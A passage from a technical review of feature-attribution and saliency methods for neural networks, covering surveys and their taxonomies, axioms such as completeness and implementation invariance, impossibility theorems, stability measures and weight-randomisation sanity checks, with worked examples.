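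Jeanneret and colleagues change the network instead of the attribution method. In their Hindered Transformer, patches exchange information only through a pooling step that averages neighbouring patches in two-by-two blocks. Attention feeds only the class token, which goes through no other nonlinear step before the final layers. The class score is therefore a sum of one contribution per patch and layer, and the saliency map shows these contributions over the image. This approach requires training a new model and loses some accuracy, though the researchers consider the loss reasonable.

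Even this sum involves some choices. Part of the score comes from biases and the class token's starting value, and Jeanneret and colleagues spread that part evenly over the patches. They also divide a pooled block's contribution equally among its patches. The attention weights sum to one across the patches, so removing one patch would raise the weights of the others, and the score would not fall by the amount of that patch's contribution.

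## The main surveys and how they classify the methods

There are too many attribution methods to compare one by one, so surveys group them into families, but they define the families differently. Some group methods by the formula they use, some by how much access to the network they need, and some by what their scores measure. The choice matters in practice because readers will expect methods in the same family to fail in the same situations.

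### Five choices behind every score

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, cover methods that explain single predictions with additive scores. They describe the methods by five choices:

- The value function determines what counts as the model's output when some features are absent. Shapley methods depend on it most.
- The reference is the baseline, which matters for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.
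- The path is the route from the baseline to the input, a straight line in Integrated Gradients.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs LIME, occlusion and RISE try out.
- The conservation rule determines what quantity LRP and DeepLIFT pass back through the layers.

This works well for Integrated Gradients, since anyone who knows the baseline and the path can reproduce the scores. It works less well for Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which the survey does not list as examples of any of the five. Guided Backpropagation is distinguished by its rule for which signals can pass back through a ReLU, and it has no baseline, path, masks or conservation property.

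The gap affects one of the survey's main conclusions. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation use none of these, so they cannot differ on them. But at the baseline of the "or" function, the gradient is $(1,1)$ and Guided Backpropagation gives $(0,0)$. This difference comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation's altered backward rule, so the principle would need to include the backward rule to cover such cases.

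Between January and April 2025, they searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the proceedings of the main conferences for work published from 1953, the year of Shapley's original paper, to the end of 2024. They kept a paper if it contributed to the comparison, for example by introducing a method, proving something about one or documenting a failure. This left 105 works, of which 56 introduce methods and 20 concern evaluation. They do not claim to have found everything, and because they picked papers to suit the taxonomy, the counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of work is. The survey mostly leaves out counterfactual, example-based and concept-based explanations, as well as models simple enough to read directly. It also includes a table of axioms and a reporting checklist.

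### A survey of the theory

Sarpong and Commey compare their survey with ten earlier ones and find that none has a table that checks methods against axioms. The comparison leaves out the survey closest to their own, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues), which appeared in August 2025, after their search had ended.

Deng and colleagues review only theoretical work, because experimental tests often contradict one another and none is generally accepted. They divide the theory into three parts: unification (proofs that several methods are cases of one formula), rationale (work on why that formula should measure importance), and evaluation (proofs that methods have or lack a given property).

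For unification, they sort the methods twice. The first sorting follows the formulas that the methods' inventors used, and puts each method into one of seven families:

- modified gradients
- gradient times input
- layer-wise backpropagation
- perturbation
- searches for the smallest set of features whose removal most lowers the output
- local surrogates, such as the linear model that LIME fits
- combinations of attention weights

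The second sorting follows proofs that a method can take another mathematical form. It also has seven groups, but a method can belong to several of them. One group takes in 14 methods by splitting the change in the output into the effect of each feature on its own and the effects of features in combination. In the "or" function, each input alone adds 1, so the combination must contribute −1 to bring the total to 1. Occlusion charges the full −1 to each input, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The Shapley value divides it equally, which gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. These are the same scores as before, but now one can see exactly where the two methods part. (The formal derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which the kink in a ReLU does not strictly allow, but the function's four values are enough to work out the split.)

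Shapley values belong to five of these groups and Integrated Gradients to four. Deng and colleagues take membership in several groups as a sign of theoretical soundness, though not as a guarantee of faithfulness. The sign is weak, because a method's count goes up whenever someone publishes a new way of rewriting it, and so partly reflects how much attention theorists have paid to the method. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may belong to groups where nobody has yet placed them.

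The four kinds of rationale are sensitivity to small changes, allocation of effects, approximation by a simpler model, and intervention on the input. Deng and colleagues also ask how strictly each method follows its rationale. Occlusion, for instance, intervenes on one feature and keeps the others at their present values. A stricter causal measure, the average causal effect, also averages over the values the other features could take. For $x_1$ in the "or" function at $(1,1)$, occlusion gives 0. If $x_2$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average causal effect is 0.5, because $x_1$ makes a difference only when $x_2$ is 0.

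The two surveys differ on what it means when methods disagree. Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution is truly faithful, so they argue that some of the methods must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption and treat different scores as measuring different things. The different but correct scores for the "or" function support their view. But a method's scores may also measure nothing clearly defined, and proofs about what the method computes are more useful for detecting this than a list of its design choices.

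Deng and colleagues have no section on how they found their papers, so it is hard to judge what they might have missed.

### Narrower surveys

Wang and colleagues restrict themselves to gradient methods, partly because a search for "explainable AI" returns more than 200,000 results. They use four classes:

- Vanilla gradients come from a backward pass, with or without altered rules.
- Integrated gradients accumulate along a path from a baseline.
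- Bias gradients also share out the contribution of the network's bias terms, which the gradient alone leaves out.
- Post-processing methods add noise to the input to get cleaner maps.

Unlike the other three classes, the last can be applied on top of almost any gradient method. The survey excludes perturbation, surrogate and decomposition methods, although it includes LRP, a decomposition method, as a near-equivalent of gradient times input. Wang and colleagues justify their focus partly by saying that gradient methods are designed to satisfy axioms such as completeness. This is true of Integrated Gradients, but not of the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation, which are both in their first class. Like the survey of theory, theirs has no section on how they selected papers.

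*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) covers convolutional networks for images. The work was done in autumn 2020 and is of little help with transformers. It distinguishes gradient-based methods, which need the network's parameters, from perturbation-based methods, which need only its outputs. A third category, contrastive methods, explains why the model chose one class and not another. This category is defined by the question rather than by access to the network, so it could overlap with the other two. The survey also includes useful practical details. For example, one method that replaces each patch of an image with plausible content instead of a grey square takes an average of 70 minutes per explanation on the VGG-16 network, even with a graphics processor.

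Two other surveys from 2024 have different aims. Lyu and colleagues organise their survey of explanation methods for language around faithfulness. Mandler and Weigand's survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* combines a review with a benchmark.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining by Removing*, start from a single idea, the removal of features, and show that 26 methods are versions of it. As Deng and colleagues summarise the framework, each of these methods settles three things:

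- The first is how to remove a feature. One can insert a fixed value, draw a value from the data at large, or draw one from data that match the features still present.
- The second is which output to explain, such as the predicted probability or the model's loss on the correct answer.
- The third is how to summarise the influence, which is where occlusion, Shapley values and RISE differ.

This framework covers fewer methods than the general surveys but is the easiest to use in an experiment. If two removal methods disagree, researchers can change one component at a time to see which causes the disagreement.

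### The same four methods in each classification

The table shows where each classification puts Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

| Classification | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey | Gradient and backpropagation | Path-based | Gradient and backpropagation | Perturbation |
| Deng and colleagues, by original formula | Modified gradient | Gradient times input | Gradient times input | Local surrogate |
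| Deng and colleagues, by rewritten formula | Non-negative backpropagation | Modified gradient times input; game theory; path integral; Taylor interaction | Taylor interaction | Additive; feature removal |
| Wang and colleagues | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradient | Vanilla gradient | Outside its scope |
| Abhishek and Kamath | Gradient-based | Gradient-based | Gradient-based | Perturbation-based |
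| Covert and colleagues | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Feature removal |

The surveys differ most in how they classify Integrated Gradients. In their first classification, Deng and colleagues group it with gradient times input because its last step multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey classify it by the path from baseline to input, because the scores depend on that path.

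Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by values, but it uses the activation maps of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Deng and colleagues therefore put it next to Integrated Gradients, while Wang and colleagues classify it by its single backward pass and put it next to Guided Backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey treat it as a gradient method in their main diagram but give Grad-CAM and its relatives a separate row in one of their summary tables.

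The family a surveyor assigns LIME to depends on whether they consider its masking or its linear model essential. KernelSHAP follows almost the same procedure as LIME, fitting the same kind of model with different weights, but Sarpong and Commey put it in a different family, the Shapley methods, because it estimates Shapley values.

Most of the classifications put Guided Backpropagation with the plain gradient because both take one backward pass. The second classification by Deng and colleagues separates them and groups Guided Backpropagation with DeconvNet and the z-plus rule of LRP, because all three pass signals back using only non-negative weights. This is the most useful placement in the table for judging faithfulness, since theorists have proved results about the whole group, as the next section explains.

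### How researchers evaluate their explanations

Other reviews classify the tests instead of the methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five ran an evaluation with users.

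These figures cover all of explainable AI, although feature-importance scores were the most common type of explanation. They stop at 2020, so they may not describe current practice. Their standard for evaluation is also lenient, because a paper with even one quantitative test is not counted as relying on examples alone.

To classify the quantitative tests, Nauta and colleagues looked at 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. They sorted the tests by twelve properties of a good explanation:

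| What the property concerns | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (truth to the model), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour it covers), consistency (the same result each time), continuity (similar results for similar inputs), contrastivity (different results for different classes), covariate complexity (how complicated its features are) |
| Presentation | Compactness (size), composition (format), confidence (whether it conveys uncertainty) |
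| User | Context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with what people already believe), controllability (whether the user can adjust it) |

Correctness corresponds to faithfulness, and coherence is close to plausibility. Completeness, however, does not mean that the scores add up to the change in the output.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) carried out a more recent review, *Unifying VXAI*, of tests that need no human participants. They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews under which authors account for every paper they find and reject. They report reviewing 1,459 papers, screening 866 in full and including 362, each of which proposed a test or a variant of one. The numbers in their flow chart add up to slightly less, 1,430 records and 853 full texts, but the number of included papers is the same.

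Only six of the 362 came from the database search. A manual search supplied 39, and the other 317 came from following citations. The database search supplied so few because it targeted earlier reviews, and the queries printed in the preprint, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), include the words "survey" and "review". Dembinsky and colleagues then traced references back to the original papers. This finds tests that others have already noticed efficiently, but it can easily miss a recent one that nobody has cited yet.

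They merged the tests they found into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and 25 apply to feature attributions. The number of papers behind each group varies greatly, with a median of five:

| Kind of test | Papers proposing a version |
|---|---|
| Comparison with an annotated or synthetic dataset | 119 |
| Altering features in the order the explanation suggests | 75 |
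| Size of the explanation | 51 |
| Retraining the model | 10 |
| Randomising the model's weights | 5 |
| Randomising the training data | 2 |

These counts cover proposals and do not show how often researchers use each test. Two papers on randomising training data could matter more than fifty on counting the features in an explanation. The largest group also combines synthetic datasets with human-annotated ones. With a synthetic dataset, the experimenter can know which features the model should need, but a high score on a dataset with human annotations may reflect only plausibility. Because Dembinsky and colleagues included only papers that proposed a test, their review cannot update the finding that one paper in three relies on examples alone.

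### Errors in the surveys

Surveys are useful for finding papers and seeing how the methods relate, but the experimental results they report need checking against the original papers. For example, Sarpong and Commey's table marks Integrated Gradients as passing two tests, one that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises its training labels. They cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who proposed the tests but reported a mixed result for Integrated Gradients, which a later section describes. Sarpong and Commey warn in a note to the table that results depend on the implementation, the network and the data, but the table's ticks don't record these details.

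The survey's entry for LRP has a similar problem. One table marks LRP as a whole as passing the test with randomised weights, but the evidence listed elsewhere is for the epsilon rule only. Deng and colleagues report a proof that the z-plus rule is not sensitive enough to the network's parameters, so a developer who relied on the table when using that rule would be misled.

Some of the errors concern the methods themselves. Sarpong and Commey describe Guided Integrated Gradients as following the steepest gradients, but it changes the features with the smallest gradients first. They also contradict themselves about whether the plain gradient always assigns a non-zero score to a feature that changed the output on its own. They write in one passage that it does and in another that it doesn't. The second passage is right, as the earlier example of a one-input function with a gradient of 0 shows.

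Abhishek and Kamath make the same kind of mistake when they say that the methods they discuss before DeepLIFT, including Integrated Gradients, cannot identify negative contributions. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of −1.

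## What can be proved about attribution methods

A proof about an attribution method covers every network of some kind, while an experiment covers only the networks tested. Most proofs about attribution start from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution ought to have. Completeness is one such axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues took several others from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the bill for a joint project among its users.

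### Five axioms

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The gradient fails this test on the "or" function with input $(2, 0)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Only $x_1$ has changed and the output has risen from 0 to 1, but the gradient gives $x_1$ a score of 0 because the function is flat at $(2, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues derive sensitivity from completeness, but this works only if features still at their baseline values score 0, as they do in Integrated Gradients. Otherwise, a method could give all the credit to $x_2$ in this example, which would satisfy completeness but not sensitivity.

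Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues test this with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$, because it computes an average slope at each ReLU and the two networks subtract the 1 at different points.

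Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP fails on this pair too, but that depends on how LRP treats the constants. If it assigns their share of the relevance to the inputs, it gives the same two pairs of scores as DeepLIFT. If that share stays with the constants, the epsilon rule gives $(3, -1)$ for both networks, because it then equals gradient times input.

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. At $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for $x_1 x_2$ and $(1, 0)$ for $x_1$, and it gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ for their average, as the axiom requires. Guided Backpropagation violates linearity because it discards negative gradients. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, it gives $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, -1)$.

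Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For the "or" function at $(1,1)$, this rules out giving all the credit to $x_1$.

The last axiom, dummy, is that a feature the function ignores must score 0. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, RISE with $p = 0.5$ gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5, the average output while $x_2$ is visible. DeepLIFT can also violate this axiom. A network that computes $g - f$ from the two networks above always outputs 0, so both inputs are dummies, but DeepLIFT gives them scores of $(0.5, -0.5)$ at $(3, 1)$.

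The entries below follow from the methods' formulas. "No" means that the method breaks the axiom on at least one network.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry | Dummy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RISE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
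| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT (no multiplied signals) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LIME is missing because its entries would depend on its weights and penalty. Integrated Gradients also has a small gap, because it cannot score some inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ the gradient does not exist anywhere on the straight line from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the input $(1,1)$, so the method gives no scores. The next section covers proofs that Guided Backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image.

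### Why the axioms leave the choice open

Occlusion satisfies all five axioms and gives the inputs of the "or" function attributions of $(0, 0)$ at $(1,1)$, where Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Adding completeness rules out occlusion, but not Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare Shapley values with Integrated Gradients on $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ with a baseline of zero. Shapley values divide the output of $2^{101}$ equally between the inputs. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because $x_1$ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal division naive, but a fair argument for it is that setting either input to zero makes the whole output zero.

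Sundararajan and colleagues tried to single out Integrated Gradients with a two-step proof. They first argued that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry. Both steps had flaws. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) challenged the first, and another paper found counterexamples to the second. Symmetry only matters when two features have equal values, so a method can preserve it by using the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others.

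Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with further axioms. One is that no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this leaves only averages of path methods whose paths never move a feature back toward its baseline. Shapley values are such an average, taken over all the orders in which the features can be switched on. The repaired proof also requires symmetry and affine scale invariance (changing a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius must leave its score the same), but Shapley values satisfy both. They are excluded only by the further requirement that a method use a single path, which is easier to defend as a way to save computation than as a condition for faithfulness.

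Another proof by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn uses the proportionality axiom, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For the "or" function at $(3, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ and Shapley values give $(0.5, 0.5)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and doubt that a single best method exists.

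Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy dummy, symmetry, completeness and linearity, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out. This uniqueness theorem takes the value function $v(S)$ as given, so it gives no basis for choosing one. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found so many versions in use that they considered the uniqueness result meaningless for this purpose.

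The version that averages over the data matching the features present can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. This does not contradict the theorem, because the axioms apply to $v$, and such a feature is not a dummy in $v$.

Sundararajan and Najmi observed this in data from 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used only three of the ten features, but this version of Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Inserting baseline values gave those seven scores of zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value, all ten features got identical scores.

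### What users can infer from the scores

People usually use an attribution to predict something about the model, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in *PNAS*), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked when the scores permit such inferences. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP (Shapley values applied to models). Their linearity condition is narrower than the axiom above, since it requires only that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends on its own function alone.

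The user in the theorem sees only the scores for an input $x$ and must decide between two descriptions of the model near $x$. In one, for example, the output rises with feature $j$, and in the other it falls. Let $p_0$ be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models that fit the first description, and $p_1$ the same for the second. The theorem is that

$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

however the user interprets the scores. Ignoring them and tossing a coin gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no strategy has a better guarantee than guessing.

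The proof rests on the fact that the scores depend on the output at the baseline, which may be far from $x$. For a model with one feature, completeness fixes the score as $f(x) - f(x')$. Here are three such models, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0:

| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output from 0.8 to 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ (rising) | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| B | $1.5x$ | $2 - x$ (falling) | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
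| C | $1 - 0.25x$ | $x$ (rising) | $1 - 1 = 0$ |

A and B have the same score but respond to a small increase in opposite ways. A and C are identical near the input but have different scores. Changing the function away from the input can produce any combination of local behaviour and score. Linearity extends the argument to more features, using models in which the other features contribute nothing. The gradient is 1 for A and C and −1 for B, so it distinguishes A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a feature matters within a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the neighbourhood is.

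The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, or to do so at least some of the time if it is averaged over data. The class of possible models must also include the bent functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent. A linear model cannot bend, so its scores do reveal its behaviour.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so trained networks may not behave like model B. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and how well it identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes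 did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. The image tests concerned single pixels, which is a harder task than most people use saliency maps for.

Some of the failure on the first task may come from how the experimenters read the scores. They took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. But for $f(x) = x$ with input −1 and baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives −1, although raising $x$ raises the output. Dividing the score by $x - x'$ corrects the sign. The problem arises with only one of their two baselines, the average of each feature. Integrated Gradients generally did better with the other, the minimum. This objection doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores.

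The theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from the scores to the model's local behaviour. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of its axioms, and the proof relies on that. Sarpong and Commey, among others, misreport the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a result closer to that description, a proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated, although "complete" there describes a ranking and not a sum of scores.

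Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then test it directly on the model. To find out whether a feature matters, for example, a user can change it and run the model again. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change with the input, the user can calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 when features move by up to 0.05. By the researchers' formula, five random trials detect such a change from a single feature about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features together, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

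Limiting how steep a function can be does not solve the problem for complete and linear methods, since the bent functions in the proof need not be very steep, but it may help simpler methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a polynomial's value and gradient at one point do not narrow down its values elsewhere if its degree is unlimited. Local explanations are informative for functions whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly.

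### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also ask which behaviour a method captures, but they treat the scores as the coefficients of a linear model fitted around the input. They show that eight methods differ only in where they fit the linear model and whether they match the network's outputs or its gradients:

| Method | Where it fits the linear model | What it matches |
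|---|---|---|
| Gradient | In the limit of ever smaller noise around the input | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | At noisy copies of the input | Gradients |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant) | At noisy copies of the input | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | On the line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | At the end of that line, next to the input | Gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | At randomly masked inputs, with different weights | Outputs |
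| Occlusion | At inputs that differ by one feature | Outputs |

Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from it. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the best linear model. For example, the best straight-line fit to $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ between 0 and 2 is $0.5x + 0.25$, which is wrong by up to 0.25. The gradient at $x = 2$ gives a flat line at 1, which is exact near 2 but wrong by 1 at 0.

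Han and colleagues' theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the second neighbourhood can be one the user has no interest in. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerns failures in the neighbourhood the user asked about. The practical lesson from Han and colleagues is to choose the neighbourhood first, since it determines the best linear explanation.

They also propose a check called model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear network to reproduce the network. The gradient passes because it returns the coefficients. Gradient times input returns each feature's contribution, as in the earlier investment example, so it must be divided by the inputs to recover the model. Passing this check on a linear model provides little evidence about how a method behaves on a nonlinear network.

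### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans and colleagues proposed another requirement, input-shift invariance. If someone adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it, the attributions should stay the same. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, and the input is $(1, 1)$. Adding 1 to each feature gives $(2, 2)$, and the adjusted model is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 3$. The output stays 3 and the gradient stays $(1, 2)$, but gradient times input changes from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$.

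Integrated Gradients makes the same change if the baseline stays at $(0, 0)$. If the baseline moves to $(1, 1)$ along with the data, the scores remain $(1, 2)$. Integrated Gradients can therefore satisfy affine scale invariance, which shifts the baseline together with the input, and still fail a test that leaves the baseline at zero. The failure comes from treating zero as the absence of a feature, when zero may mean black in one image format and mid-grey in another. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an image as the baseline and converting it the same way as the input.

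### Stability under small changes

Many researchers also want attributions to stay nearly the same when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues (2019) measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\|$$

A lower max-sensitivity means an explanation is more stable, but not necessarily better. A method that gave every input the same scores would have a max-sensitivity of 0, the lowest possible value, but would explain nothing.

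An unstable attribution may also be right. The gradient of the "or" function is $(1, 1)$ at $(0.49, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0)$ at $(0.51, 0.5)$. This change is accurate, because the function stops rising between the two points. SmoothGrad would make the change more gradual, but only by averaging gradients from both sides of the bend. The Integrated Gradients attribution changes only from $(0.49, 0.50)$ to about $(0.505, 0.495)$, because the total it divides between the inputs hardly changes.

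When the output itself jumps, a complete method with a fixed baseline cannot remain stable. Its scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the change in their sum must equal the change in the output. With $d$ features it follows that

$$\|a(y) - a(x)\| \ge \frac{|f(y) - f(x)|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the left side is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If an invisible change to an image lowers the "dog" logit from 9 to 1, the scores must change by a total of 8. Spread over thousands of pixels, the change may be small at each one, but it cannot be zero. A low max-sensitivity on such a model would therefore count against a method's faithfulness.

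Bilodeau and colleagues describe two related proofs. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the scores of a complete method cannot depend only on the weights that apply at the input. In the "or" function, for example, the output keeps rising while $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, so complete scores must change even though the slope is constant. Fokkema and colleagues showed that attributions that vary continuously can fail to give correct advice near a decision boundary. If a person just left of some point should move left and a person just right of it should move right, a continuous score must be zero somewhere in between, which means advising a person there not to move.

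Instability is a fault when it comes from the method rather than the model. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all use random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can give different scores. Any difference is sampling noise, and more samples will reduce it.

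## Which saliency maps ignore the model's weights, and why

An attribution can also be too stable. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains its prediction should change when random numbers replace those weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on several popular methods and found that some of the maps barely changed. Other researchers have worked out why and found the same fault in several more methods.

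### Randomising the weights

In a model randomisation test, an experimenter computes a map for a trained network, re-initialises some or all of the weights, and computes the map again for the same image. The test only compares the two maps, so it doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. If the maps are nearly identical, the method is no use for a task that depends on the weights, such as finding out why the network makes a certain error. For a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient passes the test because it equals $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes when the weights change.

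Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down, one layer at a time, until they had re-initialised the whole network. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they re-initialised a single layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. This shows which layers a map depends on.

Their largest network was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and they randomised it in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

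To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation between the signed scores
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two pictures window by window
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture

The signed and absolute correlations can have opposite signs. If three pixels score $(3, -2, 1)$ before randomisation and $(-3, 2, -1)$ afterwards, the signed correlation is −1 and the absolute correlation is 1. A heatmap that shows only absolute values would look the same before and after, although every pixel has switched between supporting and opposing the prediction.

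Adebayo and colleagues also compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to see what values the measures take for unrelated maps. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so values well above zero indicate a real resemblance.

### Which maps changed

The gradient maps changed. On Inception v3, their signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM as passing because its maps visibly changed, but this verdict depends on the measure. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, possibly because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and largely blank whatever the weights.

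The two failures were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues found no change in either, however much of the network they randomised. In one example, a trained network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the one the same network produced with entirely random weights. A doctor using the map to check the network's reasoning would therefore see almost the same thing whether or not the network had been trained.

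Part of this result came from a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the layers near the input were randomised. But their own Guided Backpropagation maps also stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, likewise found that the lower layers matter. Randomising only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, blurred the map. The reliable finding is therefore that Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers. This is still a serious fault, since those layers turn the detected patterns into a choice of class.

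Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks. The maps also still resembled the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero.

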